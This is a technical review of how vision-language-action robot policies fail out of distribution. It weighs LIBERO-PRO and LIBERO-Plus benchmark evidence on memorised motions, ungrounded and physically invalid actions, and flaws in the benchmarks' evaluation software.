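# Out-of-distribution failure and hallucinated actions in vision-language-action robot policies

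## How these policies produce actions, and what counts as a hallucinated one

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that maps camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own state to motor commands. In robotics, a "policy" is any rule that turns sensor readings into the next action. Researchers usually start with a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the internet, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. They hope that the model's general knowledge about objects such as bottles and baskets will carry over to handling them.

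These policies often do well on tasks that resemble their training data, but they also fail in odd ways. An arm may close its gripper where a bottle used to stand, or a policy may command a path straight through a box. One explanation for such failures is that the policy replays motions from its training data whether or not they fit the present scene. The other is that the mathematics of generating actions forces some invalid motions to appear between the valid ones. These explanations are compatible, and each may be right about different failures, but testing either requires knowing something about how the policy generates actions.

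### One control cycle

Suppose a robot arm faces a table with a bottle and a basket, and someone types "put the bottle in the basket". *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy from the company Physical Intelligence whose control cycle is typical. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters receives two or three camera images and the instruction. An attached network with 300 million parameters, the action head, also receives the current joint angles and produces 50 motor commands at once, each for one tick of the robot's controller. A short sequence of future actions like this is called an action chunk.

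Computing a chunk takes 73 milliseconds with three cameras and a consumer graphics card. The robot then executes only part of the chunk, 16 actions on arms that take 20 commands a second and 25 on robots that take 50. After 0.8 or 0.5 seconds respectively, the network computes a new chunk from new camera images, and the robot discards the rest of the old one. The cycle repeats until the bottle is in the basket or time runs out. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

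No new image influences the motion while the robot executes its part of a chunk. If someone slides the bottle aside just after the cameras capture an image, the arm keeps moving towards the old position for most of a second. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives an example in which computation takes 100 milliseconds and actions are 20 milliseconds apart. The first action is based on an image 100 milliseconds old, the second on one 120 milliseconds old, and the third on one 140 milliseconds old, even though the robot receives 50 commands a second. A brief reach towards a spot the object has left may therefore result only from stale information, but a reach that persists over several cycles needs another explanation.

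*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a trade-off in how often a policy uses a new observation. Executing more of each chunk makes the robot slower to respond to change, but executing less raises the risk that consecutive chunks belong to different modes, meaning separate correct ways of acting. In the paper's illustration, the current chunk passes above an obstacle and the new one passes below it. Switching between them partway through requires an acceleration unlike anything in the training data. Blending the two chunks softens the jolt but produces poor actions. Black and colleagues tried such blending on $\pi_0$ and dropped it because performance fell.

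### Learning from demonstrations

The policy acquires its skill by imitation learning. People steer a robot through a task by remote control, and the recordings pair each observation with the action that the person chose. In its simplest form, as Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, put it, this is supervised regression from observations to actions. The usual objective, behavioural cloning, is to find the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise

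$$\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\,\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(o),\,a)\,\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $o$ an observation, $a$ the demonstrated action and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of how far the policy's output lies from it.

This expression has no term for observations outside $D$, so training doesn't directly constrain what the policy does there. It also has no term for success or safety. The loss measures how closely the policy imitates the demonstrators, so if the trained arm avoids the box on the table, it does so because the demonstrators avoided it.

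The amount of repetition in training is also relevant to the replay account. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an openly available 7-billion-parameter policy trained on 970,000 demonstrations from many robots. Training made 27 passes through that dataset, whereas language models usually make one or two, and performance on real robots kept rising until the policy predicted more than 95% of the training actions correctly. So much repetition gives the policy ample opportunity to memorise particular motions. It does not show that the policy did so, since one with a sound general skill would also fit its training data closely.

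### Three kinds of action head

Plain regression works badly when demonstrators act differently in the same situation. If half of them steer the arm left around a box and half steer it right, the action with the smallest average squared error lies in the middle, and the arm hits the box. Chi and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot can go around a T-shaped block on either side before pushing it. Most VLA policies are therefore generative, meaning they sample an action from a learned distribution instead of computing a single fixed one. They differ in how the action head represents that distribution.

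A token head outputs actions as tokens, the units of a language model's vocabulary. In OpenVLA, an action consists of seven numbers, three for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA divides the usual range of each number into 256 bins and assigns each bin a token, overwriting the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary. The network then predicts seven tokens in sequence, as it would predict words. The original OpenVLA predicts a new action at every control step, about six times a second. $\pi_0$-FAST, a relative of $\pi_0$, first compresses a whole chunk of actions, so its token sequence varies in length (*SCALE*, 2026).

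A diffusion head generates action chunks by removing noise. During training, the designers add random noise to demonstrated chunks, and the network learns to predict that noise. At run time, the head starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the noise it predicts until a usable chunk remains. Chi and colleagues found that ten passes, which took about a tenth of a second, were enough on their real robots. The starting noise helps determine the final chunk, so one draw may produce a chunk that goes left around the block and the next may produce one that goes right.

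Flow matching, the method in $\pi_0$, is a close variant. The network learns a velocity field, which gives for every half-finished chunk the direction in which to change it. Sampling repeats one step:

$$A^{\tau+1/n} = A^{\tau} + \frac{1}{n}\,v_\theta(A^{\tau},\,o,\,\tau).$$

Here $A^0$ is the latent noise, an array of random numbers of the same size as the chunk. The observation $o$ consists of images, instruction and joint angles; $v_\theta$ is the learned velocity field; and $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1 in $n$ equal steps, ten in the case of $\pi_0$. The result, $A^1$, is the chunk sent to the robot. $A^0$ is the only source of randomness, so for a fixed observation the same latent noise always gives the same chunk, and a slightly different draw gives a slightly different chunk. Soh and Lim (2026) use this smoothness to derive their theorems about invalid actions in *Action Hallucination in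 Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*.

These types overlap. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) describes a head that uses bins like OpenVLA's but fills in a whole chunk of tokens in parallel, then revises the uncertain ones over several rounds, as a diffusion head would. It matters which head a failing policy has, because an argument about smooth latent noise may not apply to a head that chooses between separate tokens.

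### Out-of-distribution in what respect?

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training data, but the term is of little use without saying how the input differs. The scene may have changed, with a new tablecloth, a dimmer lamp or a toy beside the bottle. The bottle may be thirty centimetres to the left of where it stood in training. Someone may have knocked the camera, so that a familiar table appears from a strange angle. The arm may start from a pose that no demonstrator used. The instruction may have new wording or specify a new task.

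Policies may handle some of these better than others. In 2024 *OpenVLA* summarized earlier findings that policies trained for individual skills could extend their behaviour to new object positions and lighting, but did poorly with extra or unfamiliar objects and with instructions they had not seen in training. Later benchmarks that move objects systematically show that the claim about new positions needs qualifying.

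A robot's own behavior can also produce unfamiliar inputs, even when nobody has touched the scene. If the gripper tips a bottle over, the next image shows the bottle on its side, which is rare in the training data because careful demonstrators seldom knock bottles over. Discussing their own training data, Black and colleagues note that high-quality demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a policy trained only on them does not learn to recover. They therefore mix in a large body of rougher data. Without such data, a small error leads to an unfamiliar state, where a larger error is more likely. Roboticists call this compounding error. Timing can also make inputs unfamiliar. Black, Galliker and Levine observe that if the robot halts while the network computes, the pauses alter the arm's dynamics relative to the demonstrations.

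All of these are natural shifts, unlike a deliberate attack, in which an adversary searches for an image patch or wording that makes the policy fail.

### What counts as a hallucinated action

The word "hallucination" came to robotics from language models, where it means fluent output that is false or has no support in the source. Soh and Lim keep the idea of checking output against an external standard and replace truth with physical validity. Let $s$ be the true physical state of robot and surroundings, and $a$ an action or a chunk. Their test is a function

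$$f_{\text{phys}}(s,a)\in\{0,1\},$$

equal to 1 if executing $a$ from $s$ respects the relevant physical and environmental constraints, and 0 otherwise. For a chunk the test covers every intermediate state, so a path that ends in a safe place but cuts through the box on the way still scores 0. Soh and Lim call a sampled action with $f_{\text{phys}}=0$ an action hallucination. "Physically invalid action" is the more specific name. Besides collisions it covers commands that exceed the limits of a joint or require the arm to jump instantly from one place to another.

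They add a version for whole rollouts. With goal set $\mathcal{G}$, the states in which the bottle is in the basket, a sequence of $T$ actions passes under this condition:

$$f_{\text{plan}}=1 \iff f_{\text{phys}}(s_t,a_t)=1 \text{ for all } t<T \ \text{ and } \ s_T\in\mathcal{G}.$$

Every other sequence is a plan hallucination. "Plan" here means the actions the robot carries out, whether or not it has a separate planning module. The definition is very broad because it depends only on the outcome, whatever the cause. If a task can be solved, every failed rollout is a plan hallucination, including one in which the arm was slow and ran out of time.

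Other researchers judge actions against the camera image. In *Entropy-optimized contrastive decoding for hallucination suppression in vision-language-action models*, Qiu, Fan and colleagues (2026) use "action-level hallucination" for an action that is inconsistent with the visual observation. Such an action may still be physically possible. A physically possible action aimed at something that the present scene or instruction does not contain is called an ungrounded action. "Hallucinated action" covers both physically invalid and ungrounded actions.

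The two usages point to different suspected causes. Qiu and colleagues attribute hallucinated actions to weaknesses inherited from the vision-language model. As evidence, they show that changing how OpenVLA's tokens are chosen raises its success rate. This is indirect support at best, since a better choice of tokens could help for several reasons. Soh and Lim examine the action head, and they give the policy complete knowledge of the true state so that faulty perception cannot explain the result.

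Three rollouts of the bottle task show how the definitions divide the cases.

| What the arm does | $f_{\text{phys}}$ | Fits scene and instruction? | $f_{\text{plan}}$ | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes its gripper on empty air where the bottle stood before someone moved it | 1 | No | 0 | Ungrounded action |
| Drives through a box that stood in the same place in every demonstration | 0 | Yes, it is heading for the bottle | 0 | Physically invalid action |
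| Lifts the bottle and hovers safely beside the basket until time runs out | 1 | Yes | 0 | Failure without a hallucinated action |

The grasp at empty air is hard to classify. Soh and Lim allow $f_{\text{phys}}$ to include task-specific constraints. If one of these is "the gripper must close around an object", the grasp scores 0 and counts as physically invalid, even though the motion is the same. Limiting the test to physics and the environment avoids this and separates two failures that probably need different fixes. It can also be hard to tell from video whether a gripper that closes two centimetres beside a bottle is only imprecise or is repeating an old motion. Distinguishing the two requires moving or removing the bottle and checking whether the motion changes, which is the kind of test the LIBERO-PRO benchmark provides.

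The box in the second row shows that a policy can hallucinate an action even when the scene is in-distribution. The table, camera, instruction and obstacle all match the demonstrations, and the fault can lie entirely in how the action head turns latent noise into motion.

An unfamiliar scene also need not cause failure. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for VLA policies, cites earlier evaluations with success rates of 80–90% on tasks seen in training and 30–60% on unseen ones. These figures are rough because the evaluations used different robots and tasks. Still, they imply that an alarm that fired at every unseen task would interrupt many rollouts that were going to succeed, and that a monitor for unfamiliar tasks alone would miss the 10–20% of rollouts that fail on familiar tasks.

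### The test settings

Much of the evidence comes from three settings. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 simulated tasks for studying robots that learn one task after another. Each task has 50 remote-controlled demonstrations, and the tasks are grouped into suites that vary the layout, the objects, the goal or a mixture of these. SimplerEnv simulates two real robot set-ups, and *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) reports that success rates in the simulator correlate strongly with those on the physical robots. *DROID* (2024) provides 76,000 real demonstrations from 564 scenes in 52 buildings, along with a guide to reproducing the robot hardware so that other laboratories can test policies on the same equipment.

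## LIBERO-PRO: policies that reach for objects that are not there

Most researchers now use LIBERO as a general test of VLA policies. They fine-tune a policy on demonstrations from four suites of ten tasks each, then count its successes on the same forty tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the resulting scores, often above 90%, mostly reflect memorisation.

### Why a high LIBERO score can mislead

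Zhou and colleagues describe a task as

$$\tau = (\ell,\ \mathcal{O},\ \mathcal{E},\ p_0,\ G),$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction, $\mathcal{O}$ the set of objects, $\mathcal{E}$ the environment, $p_0$ the distribution of starting states and $G$ the goal. In the standard test everything except $p_0$ is identical to training, and $p_0$ changes so little that a person can barely see the difference.

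In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues measured how little the starting positions vary between test states. In the LIBERO-Object suite, each task file says the target's starting position should be drawn from a 5-centimetre square. Yet in six of the ten tasks the target starts at the same point in all 50 saved test states, and in the other four its position varies by less than 2 centimetres. The other three suites have average spreads of 2.9 to 4.9 centimetres, so describing their variation as "barely visible" is a slight exaggeration.

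Allada and colleagues then used a controller that receives neither an image nor an instruction. It looks up the task number and reaches for the target's average saved position. It succeeded in 25 of 30 rollouts of a task to put alphabet soup in a basket. When they drew the soup's position from the full square, it succeeded in 10 of 30, while the same controller, given the true position, succeeded in all 30. A robot can therefore do well on this task without seeing anything. The experiment does not establish whether any trained policy works this way.

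### What happens when one thing changes

LIBERO-PRO changes one part of the task at a time. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ (a successor to $\pi_0$ with broader training data) with 50 rollouts per task. They used a separately fine-tuned version of OpenVLA for each suite, but a single version each of $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ for all four. The success rates, averaged over the four suites, were as follows.

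| What changes | Example | OpenVLA | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Standard LIBERO | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Object appearance | A red cup becomes blue | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Object position | The cup stands elsewhere | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Instruction wording | "Pick up" becomes "grab" | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Task | "Pick up the bottle" becomes "pick up the bowl" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
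| Environment | A different workspace | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

The high scores for appearance and wording are weak evidence of understanding. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) points out that a policy can get them by repeating almost the same motion and ignoring the change. The position and task rows are stronger evidence because the old motion no longer works in those tests.

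On the LIBERO-Goal suite, $\pi_{0.5}$ averaged 0.38 after position changes, while OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ scored 0. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 88% to 98% of rollouts on four of the ten tasks and in none on the other six. For example, it put the bowl in the drawer almost every time but never put it on the plate. This may be partly because the test swaps the positions of particular objects, so the size and direction of the move differ from task to task.

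A flaw in the evaluation software may explain the near-zero scores for changed tasks. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, found that the benchmark's software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. With the usual evaluation scripts, the policy is told to fetch the bottle while the simulator checks whether it has fetched the bowl, so a policy that followed its instruction perfectly would score zero. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which published scores this affects. They cite an independent re-run, posted in an online issue thread, in which $\pi_{0.5}$'s average rose from 0.04 to 0.26 once it received the new instruction. That is still poor, but the zeros in this row should carry little weight in an argument about memorisation.

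### Removing the target and garbling the instruction

Zhou and colleagues also ran diagnostic trials to examine what the arm does. They present the results as image sequences and plotted paths, and for most trials they refer only to "the model" without naming it. They do not report how often they repeated each trial, so the results show that a behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

In one trial, LIBERO-PRO removed the target object. The arm followed almost the same path as before and went through the motion of grasping. The action was clearly ungrounded, and poor object localisation cannot explain it, since there was no object to locate. But every demonstration contains the target, so the policy had no chance to learn what to do without it, and its action head has to produce a chunk of actions regardless. The trial shows that the rest of the scene is enough to trigger the familiar motion,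 but the policy might still respond to a target it could see somewhere else.

Zhou and colleagues also moved the target while leaving it in view, and the policy again followed nearly the same path to the old position. This is the best evidence for replay among the trials, because a policy that looked for the object and misjudged its position should at least shift its reach.

A different test replaces the target object. Given the instruction "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", the policy succeeded when a similar-looking bottle of dressing it had never seen replaced the original. When alphabet soup replaced the dressing, the arm reached for the soup. This action is also ungrounded, although the policy may have located the soup correctly. It failed to connect the words "salad dressing" to the right object.

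The test with nonsense instructions has a similar limitation. Given "xxx" or "fdsgfdsgsd", the policy still put the salad dressing in the basket. It did not need the words, but a policy that ignored language and tracked the bottle accurately would have done the same. The words are also easy to ignore in LIBERO because training pairs each instruction in this suite with essentially one layout. Allada and colleagues found that the ten targets in LIBERO-Object occupy only two places on the table, five at each. The LIBERO-Plus benchmark includes a related test with blank instructions.

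In the last trial, the policy could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but consistently failed when one instruction asked for both. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the policy replaying motions that resemble those in training. This result is the weakest support for their conclusion, because longer tasks offer more chances to fail. The second half of the task also begins with a bowl already on the stove and the arm in an unusual pose, so the policy could have failed simply because it handles unfamiliar states poorly.

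The reaches in the removal and relocation trials are physically possible, so Soh and Lim's explanation, that generating actions forces some invalid motions to appear between valid ones, hardly applies to them. Replay is a better explanation, though the evidence doesn't prove it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, describes the same behaviours but says that they "do not by themselves establish memorization".

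The newer benchmark includes a more direct test of whether policies use what they see. The target moves during a rollout, and the test compares success with live camera images against success with images frozen just before the move. OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA, succeeded in 5.4% of rollouts with live images and in none with frozen ones. The reported figures imply that live images raised success by about 51 percentage points when nothing moved. So the policy relied on the camera in familiar scenes but gained little from it once the target had moved. It might, for example, use images to track its progress along a memorised path.

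### How far an object can move

Zhou and colleagues also moved the target by increasing distances. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ fell to zero success beyond about 0.2 units, and $\pi_{0.5}$ beyond about 0.4. The paper does not define the unit, but Singh and Kanjilal worked out from the released task files that each step of 0.1 is 7 centimetres, so the limits are about 14 and 28 centimetres. This test covers only LIBERO-Object and moves the target along one table axis at a time, whereas objects exchange places in the position test above.

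Singh and Kanjilal repeated the displacement test with the official LIBERO version of $\pi_{0.5}$, using 200 rollouts at each distance.

| Distance moved | Success along one axis ($x$) | Success along the other ($y$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 cm | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 14 cm | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 21 cm | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 28 cm | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 35 cm | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Half of the rollouts at 35 centimetres were impossible because the target was out of reach, the basket was off the table or the task file would not load. $\pi_{0.5}$ also failed all the feasible rollouts at that distance. At 28 centimetres along the $x$ axis, all the layouts were feasible, and Singh and Kanjilal's own policy, RageVLA, succeeded in 86.5% of them.

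The 7-centimetre row is evidence against a strict version of the memorisation claim. Allada and colleagues shifted their lookup controller's grasp point and found that, on two tasks, a 2-centimetre error caused many failures and a 4-centimetre error made every rollout fail. If $\pi_{0.5}$ had returned to the trained position, it should have missed an object 7 centimetres away, but it succeeded more than nine times out of ten. The comparison is rough, since the two systems control the gripper differently and the lookup experiment was small, but it strongly suggests that $\pi_{0.5}$ can adjust its reach over short distances.

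It is less clear what $\pi_{0.5}$ does when the object is moved further. It may replay a trained motion, or it may try to reach the new position and do so badly. Success rates cannot distinguish these possibilities, because both count as failures. One would need to record whether the points where the gripper closes cluster around the old position or scatter around the new one. An experiment with cups on a real robot, at the edge of the trained workspace, offers another way to examine this. The case for replay is stronger for OpenVLA and $\pi_0$, which fail at shorter distances, but Zhou and colleagues' numerical results do not settle the question for those policies either.

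### Is narrow training data to blame?

Singh and Kanjilal think the problem begins with the demonstrations. Demonstrations of any one task show nearly the same layout, so a policy never has to separate what an object is from where it stands. It can fit such data almost as well by memorizing where the bottle always stands as by locating the bottle visually.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* partly supports this with a fine-tuning experiment. It trained $\pi_{0.5}$ further on altered versions of eight tasks, with ten demonstrations per task, and then tested it on different tasks. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the robot's path, but only from 61.9% to 68.8% with the target moved, which is the weakness at issue here. Even before this training, $\pi_{0.5}$ scored much higher with moved targets than it did on LIBERO-PRO's position test, which suggests that these moves were easier to handle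 than LIBERO-PRO's.

Training on narrow data doesn't always produce the collapse. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports a model trained only on LIBERO that scored 57.5% after position changes, against 20.8% for $\pi_{0.5}$. It did worse than $\pi_{0.5}$ when objects changed appearance, scoring 60.2% against 96.0%. The policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026), which also had its final training on standard LIBERO, scored only 18.05% after position changes. These systems differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the results suggest that LIBERO's data allows memorisation without forcing it, and that how a policy learns from the demonstrations also matters.

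### Scores in late 2026

Progress is easiest to see in the position and task columns because LIBERO-PRO's total score averages over every kind of change. Singh and Kanjilal note that OpenVLA has a total of 0.52 despite solving none of the position or task tests. The figures below are averages over the four suites, rounded to whole percentages.

| Policy | Source of the figures | Position | Task |
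|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Zhou and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Zhou and colleagues | 21 | 1 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Wu and colleagues | 27 | 25 |
| HABILIS | *HABILIS Brain 0* | 18 | 21 |
| Continuous Reasoning | Wu and colleagues | 39 | 37 |
| Reasoning model trained only on LIBERO | *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* | 58 | 57 |
| RageVLA, smaller version | Singh and Kanjilal | 59 | 52 |

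*Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports an average of 45% across the position and task tests, but this is based on 100 rollouts per suite and type of change, instead of the 500 in the official protocol. Small differences between any of these policies are unreliable, particularly in the task column, where the source of the instruction can change the result a lot, as the two rows for $\pi_{0.5}$ show.

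Learned policies have nevertheless improved greatly since 2025. The best ones in the table now succeed in more than half of the position tests, where OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ almost always failed. A different kind of system, ASPIRE, may do even better. It uses a large language model to write and debug a separate robot program for each task. Singh and Kanjilal say it came close to full success on the position and task tests with its strongest model. ASPIRE uses its own set of layouts and receives depth and segmentation data, so its results are not directly comparable with those in the table.

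## LIBERO-Plus: which changes break a policy, and by how much

A memorised motion fails when LIBERO-PRO moves the target object. It would still succeed under many other changes, such as a shifted camera or dimmer lighting, because the objects stay where they were in training. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under both kinds of change.

### Seven changes and ten policies

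Fei and colleagues took the forty standard LIBERO tasks and changed one aspect at a time. The right-hand column below is inferred from the nature of each change; they did not measure it.

| Change | What varies | Would the demonstrated motion still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position and aim of the camera that watches from outside | Yes |
| Starting pose | The arm's joint angles at the start | Not if the arm repeats the same relative movements |
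| Wording | The instruction becomes longer or describes objects indirectly | Yes |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | Yes |
| Background | Textures of the room and the table | Yes |
| Sensor noise | Blur or fog in the images | Yes |
| Layout | Extra objects appear, or the target moves | Usually with extra objects, rarely with a moved target |

The ten policies are OpenVLA, three versions of OpenVLA-OFT, $\pi_0$, $\pi_0$-FAST, NORA, WorldVLA, UniVLA and RIPT-VLA. OpenVLA-OFT is unusual because its action head computes a single fixed chunk of actions by regression, so it isn't a generative policy. The table gives success rates in percent.

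| | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Camera | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
| Starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
| Wording | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Light | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Sensor noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 |

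Averaged over all ten policies, a new camera view lowers the success rate by 62 percentage points, a new starting pose by 60, and sensor noise by 40. Each of the other changes lowers it by 23 to 30 points. This ranking depends partly on how large Fei and colleagues made each change. For example, their camera can move back to twice its original distance, which is a bigger disturbance than most changes of tablecloth, although they describe the perturbations as modest.

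### Do these failures look like replay?

The camera result is evidence against the simplest version of the replay account, in which the policy repeats its trained motion without using the image. Moving the camera does not change the arm or the objects, so such a policy would perform just as well. $\pi_0$ lost 78 points, so its images must affect where the arm goes. The policy could still be replaying motions in a subtler way, by using the image to recognise a familiar situation and then producing the motion it learned for that situation. An unfamiliar view could then trigger the wrong motion.

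Fei and colleagues also replaced camera images with black frames. When every view was black, success fell almost to zero, even though Allada and colleagues' blind controller shows that some LIBERO tasks don't require vision. The drop shows that these policies don't simply replay a stored sequence of commands, but it cannot show how they use normal images, because black frames are far outside the training data.

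The starting-pose result fits replay better. An arm that starts ten centimetres too far left and repeats the same relative movements will end about ten centimetres too far left. Fei and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a poor understanding of the arm's geometry. Their example rollouts show arms that drift off course and stop in the wrong place, which is consistent with both explanations. Comparing the final error with the initial offset would help to separate them, since the two should match under replay.

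OpenVLA-OFT lost 60 points when the robot's starting pose changed. Soh and Lim's argument about latent noise can't explain this drop, because OpenVLA-OFT's regression head doesn't use latent noise.

### The value of a wrist camera

OpenVLA-OFT normally receives a second view from a camera on the robot's wrist. Fei and colleagues trained a version without it. The two versions scored nearly the same on standard tasks (97.1% with the wrist camera and 95.3% without), but under camera changes they scored 59.7% and 16.8%. The changes affect only the outside camera, so the wrist camera still gives the policy a familiar close-up of the gripper's surroundings.

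When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the outside view, three policies with wrist cameras still scored 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3%. These scores are much higher than $\pi_0$'s with a misplaced outside camera, even though $\pi_0$ also takes several camera images. A misleading view may lower scores more than a missing one, but this may be comparing different policies.

Fei and colleagues think the wrist camera also explains why some policies tolerate new lighting, but the evidence for this is weaker. OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA have only the outside view and lost between 50 and 72 points under new lighting. OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera lost only 27, so something else about the first three must make them fragile. The wrist camera also doesn't help with a new starting pose, where OpenVLA-OFT did slightly better without it (43.7% against 37.2%). This may be partly because moving the arm changes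 what the wrist camera sees.

### Distractors and moved targets

The layout score combines two tests, one that adds unfamiliar objects to the table and one that moves the target. For five policies, including $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST, the added objects made little difference, but moving the target caused a large drop. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies have memorised positions rather than learned what the objects are.

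The first half of that result, resistance to distractors, doesn't show that the policy has found the right object, because a policy that always reached for the same spot would also ignore them. The second half, like LIBERO-PRO's position scores, doesn't show where the arm went when it failed.

The example rollouts contain both kinds of hallucinated action. In one, the policy mistakes a nearby object for the plate, so its action is ungrounded. In another, the arm rotates too little and hits a distractor, which makes the action physically invalid. Fei and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and do not say how common each kind is.

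### When ignoring the instruction looks like robustness

Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by only 16 points, even though some rewrites were as strange as calling a plate "the flat surface used for holding food". The policy might understand such paraphrases, pick out a few key words, or ignore the instruction entirely, in which case no rewording could lower its score. Fei and colleagues doubt the key-word explanation because many of the rewrites replace the key words.

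LIBERO-Plus then tested OpenVLA-OFT with no instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on LIBERO-Object, much as in LIBERO-PRO's trial with nonsense instructions. It fell markedly only on the suite of longer tasks.

In a stronger test, Fei and colleagues kept the LIBERO-Object scenes but named a different object in both the instruction and the success check. Success dropped almost to zero. In nearly all the rollouts they examined, the arm carried out the original task, for instance picking up the alphabet soup when the instruction was to fetch the butter. These rollouts are more informative than the success rates because they show that the arm's action matched a motion from training and was not grounded in the instruction.

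This result should be checked against a log of the instructions that reached the policy. *Flex-π* (2026), which presents a newer policy, reports that the released LIBERO-Plus software builds instructions from file names, as LIBERO-PRO's does. If the policy therefore received the old instruction here too, the arm was following the instruction it was given. There is no evidence that the policy received the old instruction.

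The scores for individual suites also suggest that OpenVLA-OFT doesn't ignore language completely. With reworded instructions, it scored 99.0% on LIBERO-Object but only 53.2% on LIBERO-Goal, where several tasks share the same scene and the instruction has to distinguish them. Rewording couldn't lower the score of a policy that never used the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT probably uses the instruction when the scene alone doesn't identify the task, and then struggles with wording it hasn't seen.

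*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) traces a related weakness to training on few demonstrations, which makes a policy more likely to tie each skill to the object it was shown with.

### Two changes at once

A real robot may face a new tablecloth and a displaced camera on the same day. Fei and colleagues therefore tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 rollouts for each single change and each pair. Let $D_i$ equal 1 when change $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and let $s(a,b)$ be the success rate when $D_i=a$ and $D_j=b$. Dividing each rate by the sum of all four gives the share of successes that comes from each condition:

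$$p(a,b)=\frac{s(a,b)}{s(0,0)+s(1,0)+s(0,1)+s(1,1)}.$$

Their "compositionality gap" is the covariance of the two changes among successful rollouts:

$$\Delta_{ij}=p(1,1)-\big[p(1,0)+p(1,1)\big]\big[p(0,1)+p(1,1)\big].$$

A negative gap means that the changes do more harm together than their separate effects predict.

Take a new camera view and a new starting pose. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57.30% of rollouts with the first, 39.10% with the second and 19.05% with both. Using its standard score of 97.1% for $s(0,0)$, the four rates add up to 212.55, and

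$$\Delta=\frac{19.05}{212.55}-\frac{76.35}{212.55}\times\frac{58.15}{212.55}\approx 0.090-0.098\approx-0.009.$$

The number is hard to interpret on its own, but its sign shows whether two changes together hurt the policy more or less than their separate effects predict. The policy keeps 59% of its usual success rate with the camera change alone and 40% with the starting-pose change alone. If these effects simply multiplied, it would succeed in about 23% of rollouts with both changes. The measured rate is four points lower.

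The same calculation gives a negative gap for all fifteen pairs. The largest is for background and camera, where multiplication predicts 51% and the policy scored 38%. A new background does little harm alone but evidently makes a strange viewpoint harder to handle. Three pairs, all involving light, showed no clear interaction in Fei and colleagues' significance tests. For the other twelve, scores from testing one change at a time will tend to overstate how well a policy copes with an ordinary room.

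### Retraining, and the claim about diverse data

Fei and colleagues next took the version of OpenVLA-OFT that covers all four LIBERO suites and trained it further on altered scenes. They made the training data by replaying recorded LIBERO actions in new surroundings and keeping more than 20,000 rollouts that still succeeded. On the final benchmark, a filtered set of 10,030 altered tasks, the model's total success rate rose from 67.9% to 79.5%.

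Most of the gain came from the camera tests, where the score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The starting-pose score rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, because the training set contained no changed starting poses or moved targets. These were missing because a recorded motion can succeed under new lighting or from a new camera view, but seldom when the arm or the target starts somewhere else. The camera gain also needs qualification, since the training viewpoints were only 5 degrees from the test viewpoints.

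*An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports a similar gain for the PatchWAM policy, from 80.2% after training on standard LIBERO to 91.8% after training on altered scenes. It also cautions that robustness to visual changes may not carry over to new starting poses.

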